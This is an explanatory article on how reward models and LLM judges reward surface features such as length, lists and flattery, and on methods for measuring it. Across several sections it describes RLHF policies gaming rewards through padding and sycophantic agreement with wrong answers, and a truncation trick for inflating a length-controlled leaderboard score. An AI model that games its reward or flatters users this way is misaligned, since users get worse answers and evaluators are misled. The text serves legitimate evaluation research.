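# Detecting reward-score gains that come from surface features

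## Rewards, win rates and the surface features that can inflate them

A computer can run a program or check a sum, but most of what a language model writes, such as explanations, summaries and advice, has no automatic test of quality. Developers therefore show people, or another language model, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these preferences both to train new models and to rank finished ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on such feedback as still the predominant method where nobody can check the output directly.

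An answer can win a comparison because it is more accurate or more complete, but also because it is longer, has more bullet points, sounds more confident or compliments the reader. Length, formatting and tone are surface features, which are properties of the writing that can change while the substance stays the same. Either kind of win raises the score, so a higher score alone does not show that the answers got better.

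### From preferences to a reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the standard recipe. Their labelers read a post from the website Reddit and two summaries of it, and picked the better summary. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. The number r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

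P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which makes the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under the model. The formula has no term for quality, so if the preferred answers in the data are longer on average, giving points for length lowers the loss, and the reward model can also learn to do that.

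The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, starts as a copy of a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, one that has already learned to imitate good example answers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximize the bare score but

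R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model would have. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The second term is therefore known as the KL penalty, and β sets its price. It has two purposes in their account: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

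A developer can also use a reward model without training a policy. In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers from an existing model and keeps the one with the highest reward score.

### Win rates from judges and from votes

Developers mostly compare finished models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers a model's answer to a baseline's. The evaluator is often an LLM judge, a large language model that reads both answers and picks the better one. AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) study in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, uses an LLM judge. The tested model and a baseline model both answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a version of GPT-4 gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

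Chatbot Arena compares models using people's votes. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings converts into an expected win rate.

### One question, two answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) illustrate surface features with the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" The two replies below are made-up examples.

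- **Plain:** Regular exercise strengthens the heart and bones and improves mood.
- **Dressed up:** What an insightful question! There is absolutely no doubt that regular exercise is good for you. Its benefits are: 1) a stronger heart, 2) stronger bones, 3) a better mood.

Both replies give the same three benefits, but the second adds a compliment, confident wording, a numbered list and about twenty words. Suppose a reward model gives the plain reply 1.0 and the second 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the second reply should win 73% of comparisons. A policy that learned to add these features to every answer would score a full point higher without learning anything about exercise.

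Different evaluators reward different surface features. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models as judges and found that they chose the more flattering of two otherwise similar answers about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded answers with extra words and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, rewarded the padding, while five judges from 2026 penalized it. However, all five too often rejected the better answer when it was the padded one, and they reacted to emotional tone and invented citations at least as strongly as the older judges did.

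In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report almost no effect of length. Across 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011. But they tested only ordinary pairs of answers with one set of instructions, and a correlation near zero can result from opposite reactions that cancel out. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives a reason to suspect this, because it found that Claude and GPT-4o penalized filler but rewarded answers that were actually more complete. Most judges in that comparison leaned towards longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones.

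### Why the KL penalty does not stop this

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting towards outputs that the reward model overrates. It prevents drift towards gibberish, but it does much less to prevent drift towards fluent answers that are merely longer or more flattering.

The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has an exact form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (they write β for what is 1/β here):

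π*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret RL with a KL penalty as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The update multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. An answer with almost no prior probability stays improbable unless its score is extremely high.

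Suppose that β = 1 and that the SFT model produces a particular kind of gibberish with probability 10⁻³⁰, which the reward model mistakenly scores five points above a plain answer. Optimization multiplies the odds of this gibberish by e⁵, or about 148, so its probability rises only to roughly 10⁻²⁸. Now suppose that the SFT model already flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and that flattery adds only two points to the score. Optimization raises the odds of flattery from 0.25 to 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85, so 65% of answers now flatter the user. The penalty would be −ln(10⁻³⁰) ≈ 69 points for a policy that always produced the gibberish, and −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.6 points for one that always flattered the user in the SFT model's own words.

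Shapira and colleagues prove the general version. If a share p of the starting model's answers has some trait, optimization changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with and without the trait, and Z is the average over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny for things the model almost never writes and largest for things it writes half the time. The sign depends on the rewards, and here they have measurements. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreement had the higher average score. (Agreeing with a falsehood changes the substance of an answer, so it is worse than a compliment, but the algebra is the same.) Best-of-N selection then made agreement more common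 on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the others. Best-of-N almost never returns gibberish, because it can only choose among answers that the existing model writes. With flattery it has no such difficulty. If 20% of draws flatter and flattering answers always score highest, the best of eight draws flatters 83% of the time.

When Stiennon and colleagues optimized a policy against an early reward model until the KL divergence reached about 250, the summaries degenerated. One after another contained the phrase "negatively effecting", and many ended in "pls halp". A KL penalty can prevent a divergence that large. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found that length accounts for most of the reward gain in some training runs. They also tried tripling the penalty on three datasets. On general questions, average length rose from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words)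 to 120, compared with 230 under the normal penalty. On technical questions, it still rose from 203 to 250. On dialogue, it rose from 59 to 97, slightly more than under the normal penalty.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo among them, and Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their own training by default because they saw no benefit.

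### The counterfactual question

So the penalty cannot separate better answers from those that only look better, and researchers have to measure the difference some other way. They want to know what the score would be if the surface feature were the same and the substance unchanged.

Think of an answer as a pair, substance s and surface f. Before training the model writes (s₀, f₀), and afterwards (s₁, f₁). The gain in reward splits into two parts:

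r(s₁, f₁) − r(s₀, f₀) = [r(s₁, f₀) − r(s₀, f₀)] + [r(s₁, f₁) − r(s₁, f₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from substance, and the second is the gain from surface features. The score of the new substance with the old surface features, r(s₁, f₀), is hard to obtain because the model never wrote that answer. Researchers can estimate the score by regression over many answers, or they can have a language model write the missing answer. Simple correlation is not enough because, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, it mixes the effects of several features, and an answer with more jargon may also be longer.

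In causal inference, a confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so distorts the estimated effect. Suppose a researcher collects answers from many models and finds that longer ones win more often. Stronger models may write longer answers and also make fewer mistakes. Model strength would then be a confounder, and longer answers would win more often even if length had no effect on the judge's decisions.

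A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator because a model can win by writing longer answers. They compared one version of GPT-4 against its own ordinary answers, and its win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Much of the difference was presumably due to length.

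A confounder biases the estimate, so a researcher always wants to remove its effect. Removing a mediator's effect is a choice, and doing so gives the win rate the model would have had without that route to winning. If some real quality contributes to wins through the mediator, the adjustment removes that contribution too.

### Length is the hard case

A preference for longer answers is not in itself an error, because extra words may carry extra information, whereas a compliment can be removed without loss. The request for "as much detail as possible" probably produced both padding and useful detail, and the 64.3% figure does not separate the two. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits perceived quality into desirability, which covers things like consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which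 tends to grow with length. Stiennon and colleagues note that the right length for a summary depends on how one trades brevity against coverage.

A preference for longer text becomes an error when the added length brings no new information, or when the shorter text is better. Stiennon and colleagues tested the second case. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries. The larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. On edits that shortened the summary, the reward model's figure fell to 62.6% and the people's to 76.4%. The gap between the two suggests that the reward model overvalued length. The drop among the people may mean that they overvalued it too, or only that the shortening edits were less clear improvements.

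### People respond to style too

If people share the bias, human votes are not an unbiased standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of preference data and found that when only one of two answers had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Those answers may also have been better in other ways, so the preference may not be due to formatting alone, but a reward model trained on such data can easily learn to favor lists. Dubois and colleagues, who use Chatbot Arena as their reference, concede that its voters may attend more to surface features than to qualities that are harder to judge, such as factual accuracy.

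A judge can agree with people and still be poor at recognizing correct answers. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Raw agreement also overstates how well a judge matches human preferences, because two evaluators will often agree by chance. On MT-Bench, 85% agreement with the human labels corresponds to only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

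Researchers have approached the counterfactual from several directions, and the answers are not interchangeable.

| Evidence | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Reward gains split by length | How much of the gain remains among answers of similar length? |
| Length-controlled win rates | What would the win rate be if both answers had the same length? |
| Style-controlled leaderboard scores | How would human voters rank the models if their styles matched? |
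| Content-matched rewrites | How far does the score move when one feature changes and the substance does not? |
| Benchmarks that oppose style and correctness | Does a plain correct answer beat a polished wrong one? |
| Automatic discovery of biases | Which features raise scores without anyone having thought to test them? |
| Checks against known answers | Did the model become more correct, or only more preferred? |
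| Renewed training | Does a corrected score still track quality once a policy optimizes against it? |

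## Splitting a training run's reward gain by response length

Stiennon and colleagues tried to control for length in 2020 by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Their policies still learned to write longer summaries than the people had written, because labelers preferred longer summaries within that limit. Some of the improvement could therefore have been due to length.

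To estimate how much, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labelers' choices from which policies wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting the logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference between two policies when their summaries are equally long. This correction lowered the trained policies' win rate against the human-written summaries by about 5 points. The largest policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

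Length explained much more of the score difference in a comparison on news articles. When an article's first three sentences were used as its summary, labelers scored them 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summary. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and a regression predicted that they would have scored only 5.68 at the reference summary's length, which would remove about four fifths of their advantage.

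*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, put the length correction in the labelers' instructions. Labelers chose the summary that used its token budget better, treating a 100-token summary as having a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary as having a budget of 200. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality.

### Comparing answers within length buckets

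These corrections apply to people's judgments of finished summaries. Singhal and colleagues looked at the reward itself, and asked how much of its rise during RLHF remains among answers of similar length. They sorted the answers of the SFT model and of the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide, and compared average rewards inside each bucket. Their measure, the non-length reward gain (NRG), is

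NRG = Σ_b (n_b / n) · Δr_b

where Δr_b is the trained policy's average reward in bucket b minus the SFT model's, n_b is the number of answers from both models in that bucket, and n is the number of answers overall. Dividing NRG by the total reward gain gives the share of the gain that does not come from a move to longer answers.

Suppose there are only two buckets, and each model writes 100 answers.

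| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 80, average reward 0 | 20, average reward 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Trained policy | 20, average reward 0.1 | 80, average reward 1.1 | 0.90 |

The total gain is 0.70. The reward rose by 0.10 inside each bucket, and each bucket holds half of the 200 answers, so the NRG is 0.10, or 14% of the total gain. The other 0.60 comes from 60 of the 100 answers moving to the long bucket, where rewards are 1 point higher. If the policy had kept writing 80 short answers and 20 long ones, its average reward would have risen only from 0.20 to 0.30. Demographers split a change in a country's death rate in the same way, into changes in mortality at each age and a change in the population's age distribution.

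### Three training runs

Singhal and colleagues applied this method to three datasets of helpfulness preferences. WebGPT contains general questions with human labels. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer labeled as preferred. RLCD contains dialogues with synthetic labels. A language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful. All the models were versions of Llama-7B, and the training algorithm was PPO.

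| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before and after, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share under a tripled KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, the reward model scored the trained policy's answers almost no higher than SFT answers of the same length. Tripling the KL penalty raised the non-length share of the reward gain from 2.0% to 15.1%, but mainly because it removed much of the gain from length. The total gain fell to 0.20, and the non-length part was 0.03, about the same as before.

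The share is higher on Stack because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. After training, the average answer was about as long as the 256-token maximum. The paper adds that technical questions may also depend more on features other than length. The 53.4% is therefore weak evidence that the Stack reward model was better at recognizing substance.

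All these ratios are rough. The average rewards listed elsewhere in the paper imply a WebGPT gain of 0.39 under the tripled penalty rather than 0.20, which would cut the share from 15% to about 8%.

The paper traces the problem to the reward models. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data favored length much less. Always picking the longer answer would match only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the labels, respectively. The paper looked for the source of the stronger bias by tracking the reward model's score gap on every training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero. The few large gaps mostly favored the longer answer, including when the label favored the shorter one. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn in data that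 was otherwise hard to learn from.

Two further results suggest that PPO does not lengthen answers by itself. A reward model trained on harmlessness labels had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and optimizing against it did not make answers longer. Rebalancing the helpfulness data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones also prevented lengthening on Stack. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model, and won 57% of comparisons against the standard PPO policy. Rebalancing failed on the other datasets. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above guessing, and the RLCD reward model kept a correlation of 0.62 with length.

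### Training on length alone

If length accounts for most of the reward gain, a policy might do about as well without a learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues tested this by running PPO with the reward

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

where L is a target length: 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and the reward falls in proportion to the distance from the target. The content of the answer does not enter into it. As a baseline without any training, they drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. An LLM judge made up of 12 simulated annotators, all running on OpenAI models of the time, then compared each policy's answers with ordinary SFT answers. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in parentheses.

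| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per dataset, sampling error alone is about two points, so the learned reward and the length-only reward did equally well.

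On two of the three datasets, training on length must have changed something besides length. The longest of eight SFT answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length, yet they won only about half the time, which does not fit a judge that simply favored long answers. Such a judge could explain the results on Stack, where all four methods produced answers of about the same length and won about equally often.

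The paper suggests that the KL penalty was responsible. It penalizes repetitive filler as heavily as other gibberish, so the model can reach the target length with less penalty by writing the sort of longer, more descriptive answer that the SFT model might have given. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer still, and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. This fits the explanation, although the paper did not measure how descriptive or repetitive the answers were.

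Later work sometimes concludes more from this experiment than it supports. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) cites it as showing that length is most of what RLHF does where the aim is helpfulness. The policies trained on the learned and length-only rewards beat the SFT model about equally often, but they could have done so for different reasons. On WebGPT, the learned reward produced answers almost twice as long as the length-only reward did, so the two policies had learned different things. The experiment is better evidence that the learned reward models added nothing measurable to what a simple formula could achieve.

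### Limits of the bucket comparison

A bucket yields a comparison only if both models have answers in it. On WebGPT and Stack, standard PPO lengthened the answers so much that the two models shared few buckets, so Singhal and colleagues also reported the run with the tripled penalty. The 2.0% figure therefore comes from few shared buckets, while the 15.1% figure has better support but describes a weaker training run. The problem is worse with some current models. DatologyAI compared its 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, which writes about 30 tokens per answer, with Qwen3.5-4B, which writes 1,284. Their length distributions overlap by 2.2%, and the company concluded that it could not match the two on length. A regression, the alternative to buckets, would still give an estimate for such a pair, but only by extrapolating.

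Within a length bucket, the two models may also be answering different questions. An SFT model probably writes 200 tokens mainly when a question calls for them, whereas a policy trained to write at length does so for ordinary questions too. Some questions get higher rewards at any answer length, so comparing average rewards in the 200-token bucket could overstate or understate the policy's gain at that length.

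A more basic difficulty is that extra length can carry information. In one of the paper's samples, the question is which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model gave a short wrong answer, paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, and explained its choice in a long paragraph. In other samples, the extra length is not informative. Asked why a single closed eye sees nothing while two closed eyes see black, the trained model wrote a much longer answer than before, including the claim that the brain merges two images with too little contrast. In both cases, the bucket calculation would count any reward gained by moving to a longer bucket as a gain from length, even though the magnet answer went from wrong to right.

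The gain inside a bucket can also come from surface features other than length. Two answers of 150 tokens can differ in formatting, confidence or flattery, and the NRG includes any reward for these differences. Penalizing length alone may even push the policy towards such features, a problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines. The NRG also misses improvements that need more words, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real improvement.

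### Newer training runs

No one seems to have published a repeat of the bucket calculation on a newer model. Related experiments suggest that the very low shares from WebGPT and RLCD do not carry over to current training, although answers still tend to grow when length is not controlled. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers under ordinary PPO grew almost to the maximum length the model could generate. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt relative to one another. They say such training usually causes length inflation, meaning that outputs grow longer without getting proportionally better.

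Li and colleagues then changed the reward to discourage longer answers. They divided each answer's reward by 1 + α · (its length / the group's average length), where α sets the strength of the correction. The policy gained as much reward as under ordinary GRPO while using significantly fewer tokens, so at least some of the extra length was unnecessary for the gain. Comparing two whole runs avoids empty buckets, but the remaining gain could still come partly from other surface features.

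Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, come closest to a new version of the ratio. They first trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash on the reward alone and measured the average gain over the starting model on three benchmarks. Then they trained again with a preference for brevity and calculated how much of the gain remained when outputs were about 30% shorter. Their own method gives a brevity bonus only to answers that score above the average for their prompt. It kept 102.0% of the gain on Qwen3-4B and 98.4% on GLM-4.7-Flash. On Qwen3-4B, outputs averaged 2,845 tokens, down from the starting model's 3,792, so longer outputs cannot explain the improvement there.

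Two other methods, one from Li and colleagues, kept only 68–76% of the gain at similar lengths. If researchers had tried only those, they might have concluded that a quarter or more of the gain needed the extra words. A loss after shortening can result from the way the training shortens answers, so the best method gives the most informative figure. That figure still covers only benchmark scores, which did not all move in the same direction. Training on the reward alone raised GLM-4.7-Flash's creative writing score from 47.5 to 80.6 but lowered its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 53.0 to 40.1.

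Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report win rates in *Where and What to Reward?* that allow a similar calculation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO with no KL penalty. They trained one policy on 5,000 chat prompts against a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and another on mathematics problems with a reward only for correct final answers. On AlpacaEval, the chat policy's typical answer had 729 tokens and the mathematics policy's had about 440. Their win rates were 68.8% and 30.8%, or 61.2% and 29.9% after a regression adjusted for length. The adjustment reduced the gap from 38.0 points to 31.3, so about 82% of it remained.

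The share also varied widely during the chat policy's training. Between the fifth and tenth passes through the prompts, the ordinary win rate rose by 11.9 points, but the length-adjusted rate rose by only 2.7. Over the next five passes, the ordinary rate rose by 10.4 points and the adjusted rate by 16.1. Yin and colleagues sampled only one answer per instruction, so some of this variation is probably noise. Still, a single ratio for a whole run can depend heavily on when the run stops.

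Better reward models may partly explain the higher shares. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained against an improved reward model beat a baseline policy by an average of 12.92 percentage points across several judges while writing shorter answers. A preference for longer answers cannot explain that win, though a preference for some other surface feature could. Length and reward can still be correlated, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between them for a reward model whose training was meant to remove length bias.

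Many current models also reason at length before they answer, so their token counts cover more than the answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that output length rose quickly during RLHF of NVIDIA's reasoning model of the same name. Most of the increase was in the reasoning, and the reward model saw only the final answer, so NVIDIA did not regard the growth as an exploit of the reward model. The token counts of Weng and colleagues also include reasoning, so their 30% reduction may come largely from text that the judge never read. To repeat the 2023 calculation on a reasoning model, researchers would have to sort outputs by the length of the final answer alone.

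## Adjusting automatic win rates for length

The bucket comparison follows one model through training, but a leaderboard ranks finished models from many developers and has to adjust all their scores in the same way. Dubois and colleagues did this with a regression, as Stiennon and colleagues had in 2020, but fitted it to an LLM judge's verdicts instead of human choices. The resulting length-controlled win rate became AlpacaEval's default score in 2024.

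### How AlpacaEval scores a model

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from five existing test sets and are mostly fairly simple requests in English. The November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. It receives the two answers in random order. The win rate averages the judge's probabilities, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, scoring a model costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes.

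AlpacaEval's designers did not adjust for length at first, even though they knew their judges favored longer answers, because people favored them too. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, human annotators chose the longer one 64% of the time, and AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judges did so 65–68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a single annotator did (65.7%). The designers changed their minds once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, because developers could raise their models' rankings by making them write more.

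### The regression

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the model's answers had the same length as the baseline's. They modeled the chance that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as

P(m beats b on x) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term is the advantage of the model itself, whatever the instruction and the lengths. With that term alone, this would be a Bradley-Terry model.

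The second term is the effect of length. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The function tanh flattens out as its input grows, so extra length has less and less effect. The term is 0.76 · φ when Δ equals s, 0.96 · φ when Δ is twice s, and never more than φ. Because the formula divides Δ by s without subtracting the average difference, the term is zero exactly when the two answers are equally long.

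The third term accounts for how well each instruction suits the baseline. For example, if the baseline is unusually good at programming, most models will lose on programming questions. γ_x describes the instruction, and the ψ values describe how strongly it affects each model.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is zero, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, the sum is 0.36, and the predicted win rate is 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the predicted win rate is 40%, so the model looked better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

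The length-controlled win rate repeats this step for every instruction and averages the results:

LC win rate = 100 · average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The regression predicts how the judge would rate answers that the model never wrote, without any new judging, so the score depends on whether the regression has the right form. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 comparison of AI and human feedback, had made a similar correction to human ratings, using the predicted win rate at a length ratio of 1. The paper called this method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference.

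Dubois and colleagues fitted the model in two stages. They first estimated the difficulty of every instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together, holding ψ_m − ψ_b at 1. They then fixed those difficulties and estimated θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, from its own 805 comparisons. There is only one baseline, so its θ and ψ are constants and drop out. Fitting each model separately means that a new entry does not change any other model's score. It also means that a model's φ depends entirely on differences among its own answers, which is a problem when those answers are all long.

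A length correction could easily break two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself should score 50%, and if A beats B 59% of the time, B should beat A 41% of the time. The regression preserves both. When a model is compared with itself on identical answers, every term is zero, and σ(0) = 0.5. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so the sum also changes sign. The win probability p then becomes 1 − p, because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). In the example, swapping the models changes the sum from 0.36 to −0.36 and the win rate from 59% to 41%. After length control, it changes the sum from −0.4 to 0.4 and the win rate from 40% to 60%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not generally preserve these properties.

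### What changed on the leaderboard

Dubois and colleagues also asked models other than GPT-4 Turbo for brief and detailed answers. A score that ignores length should differ little between these answers and a model's standard ones. The table gives win rates in percent, before and after length control.

| Model | Concise answers | Standard answers | Detailed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
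| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The length correction shrank the baseline model's win-rate gap between concise and detailed answers from 41 points to 10, and almost eliminated Mixtral's. Claude 2.1's gap only fell from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly, but both shrank relative to the scores. For example, asking Claude for detail multiplied its win rate by 2.7 before the correction and by 1.7 after it. Across all the models tested, the standard deviation fell from 25% of the average score to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a model asked to be brief can leave out something the user needed.

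The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A best-of-16 system from the company Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

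Adjusting for length brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which served as the check on the new order. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which recalculates the result on resampled data, gave p = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The correlation was already high before the adjustment, probably because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, and even a biased judge can put those in roughly the right order.

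A closer match with Arena also doesn't show that the new score measures substance, since Arena's voters may respond to style too. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Arena, later added style features to its regression for this reason. Two evaluators can agree because they respond to the same surface cues, and *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for human experts. The increase from 0.94 to 0.98 is better evidence that length was distorting the judge's ranking of models more than the voters' ranking.

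### Cutting answers short on purpose

A developer can try to exploit a leaderboard's length correction. Dubois and colleagues tested one way, cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, so the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled score was 25.9%. Because the only answers left at normal length were good ones, a simple regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do very well at equal length.

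To prevent this, the official version adds a weak penalty on large values of φ. The fit then attributes poor performance to the model term first and uses length only for what is left over. The penalty reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the ordinary win rate, and had almost no effect on unmanipulated entries.

The two other corrections that Dubois and colleagues tried had different weaknesses. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and the win rate on those where it wrote less. Truncating answers raised it by 40.8 points, because a few good answers can make up an entire group. A length-normalized win rate, which divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length, rose by only 3.6 points. It was more robust to this attack than the regression, but it correlated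 slightly less well with Arena (0.96) and changed more when models were asked for detail or brevity.

### Models that always write more

The regression can estimate how length affects a model's chance of winning only if the model's responses are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes shorter. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether it is met.

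Suppose a model's answers are on average 500 words longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 150. Then tanh(Δ / s) is close to 1 for almost every instruction, and the regression can estimate only the sum of the model term and φ. If the model wins 69% of the time, that sum is about 0.8. A model term of 0.8 with φ at zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 69%, while a model term of −0.4 with φ at 1.2 gives 40%. Both fit the verdicts about equally well, so the penalty on φ largely determines which one the regression selects.

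Something like this may have happened in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the AlpacaEval instructions within set word ranges and scored these answers against its ordinary ones, which average 364 words.

| Requested length | Average words | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–200 words | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
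| 200–400 words | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

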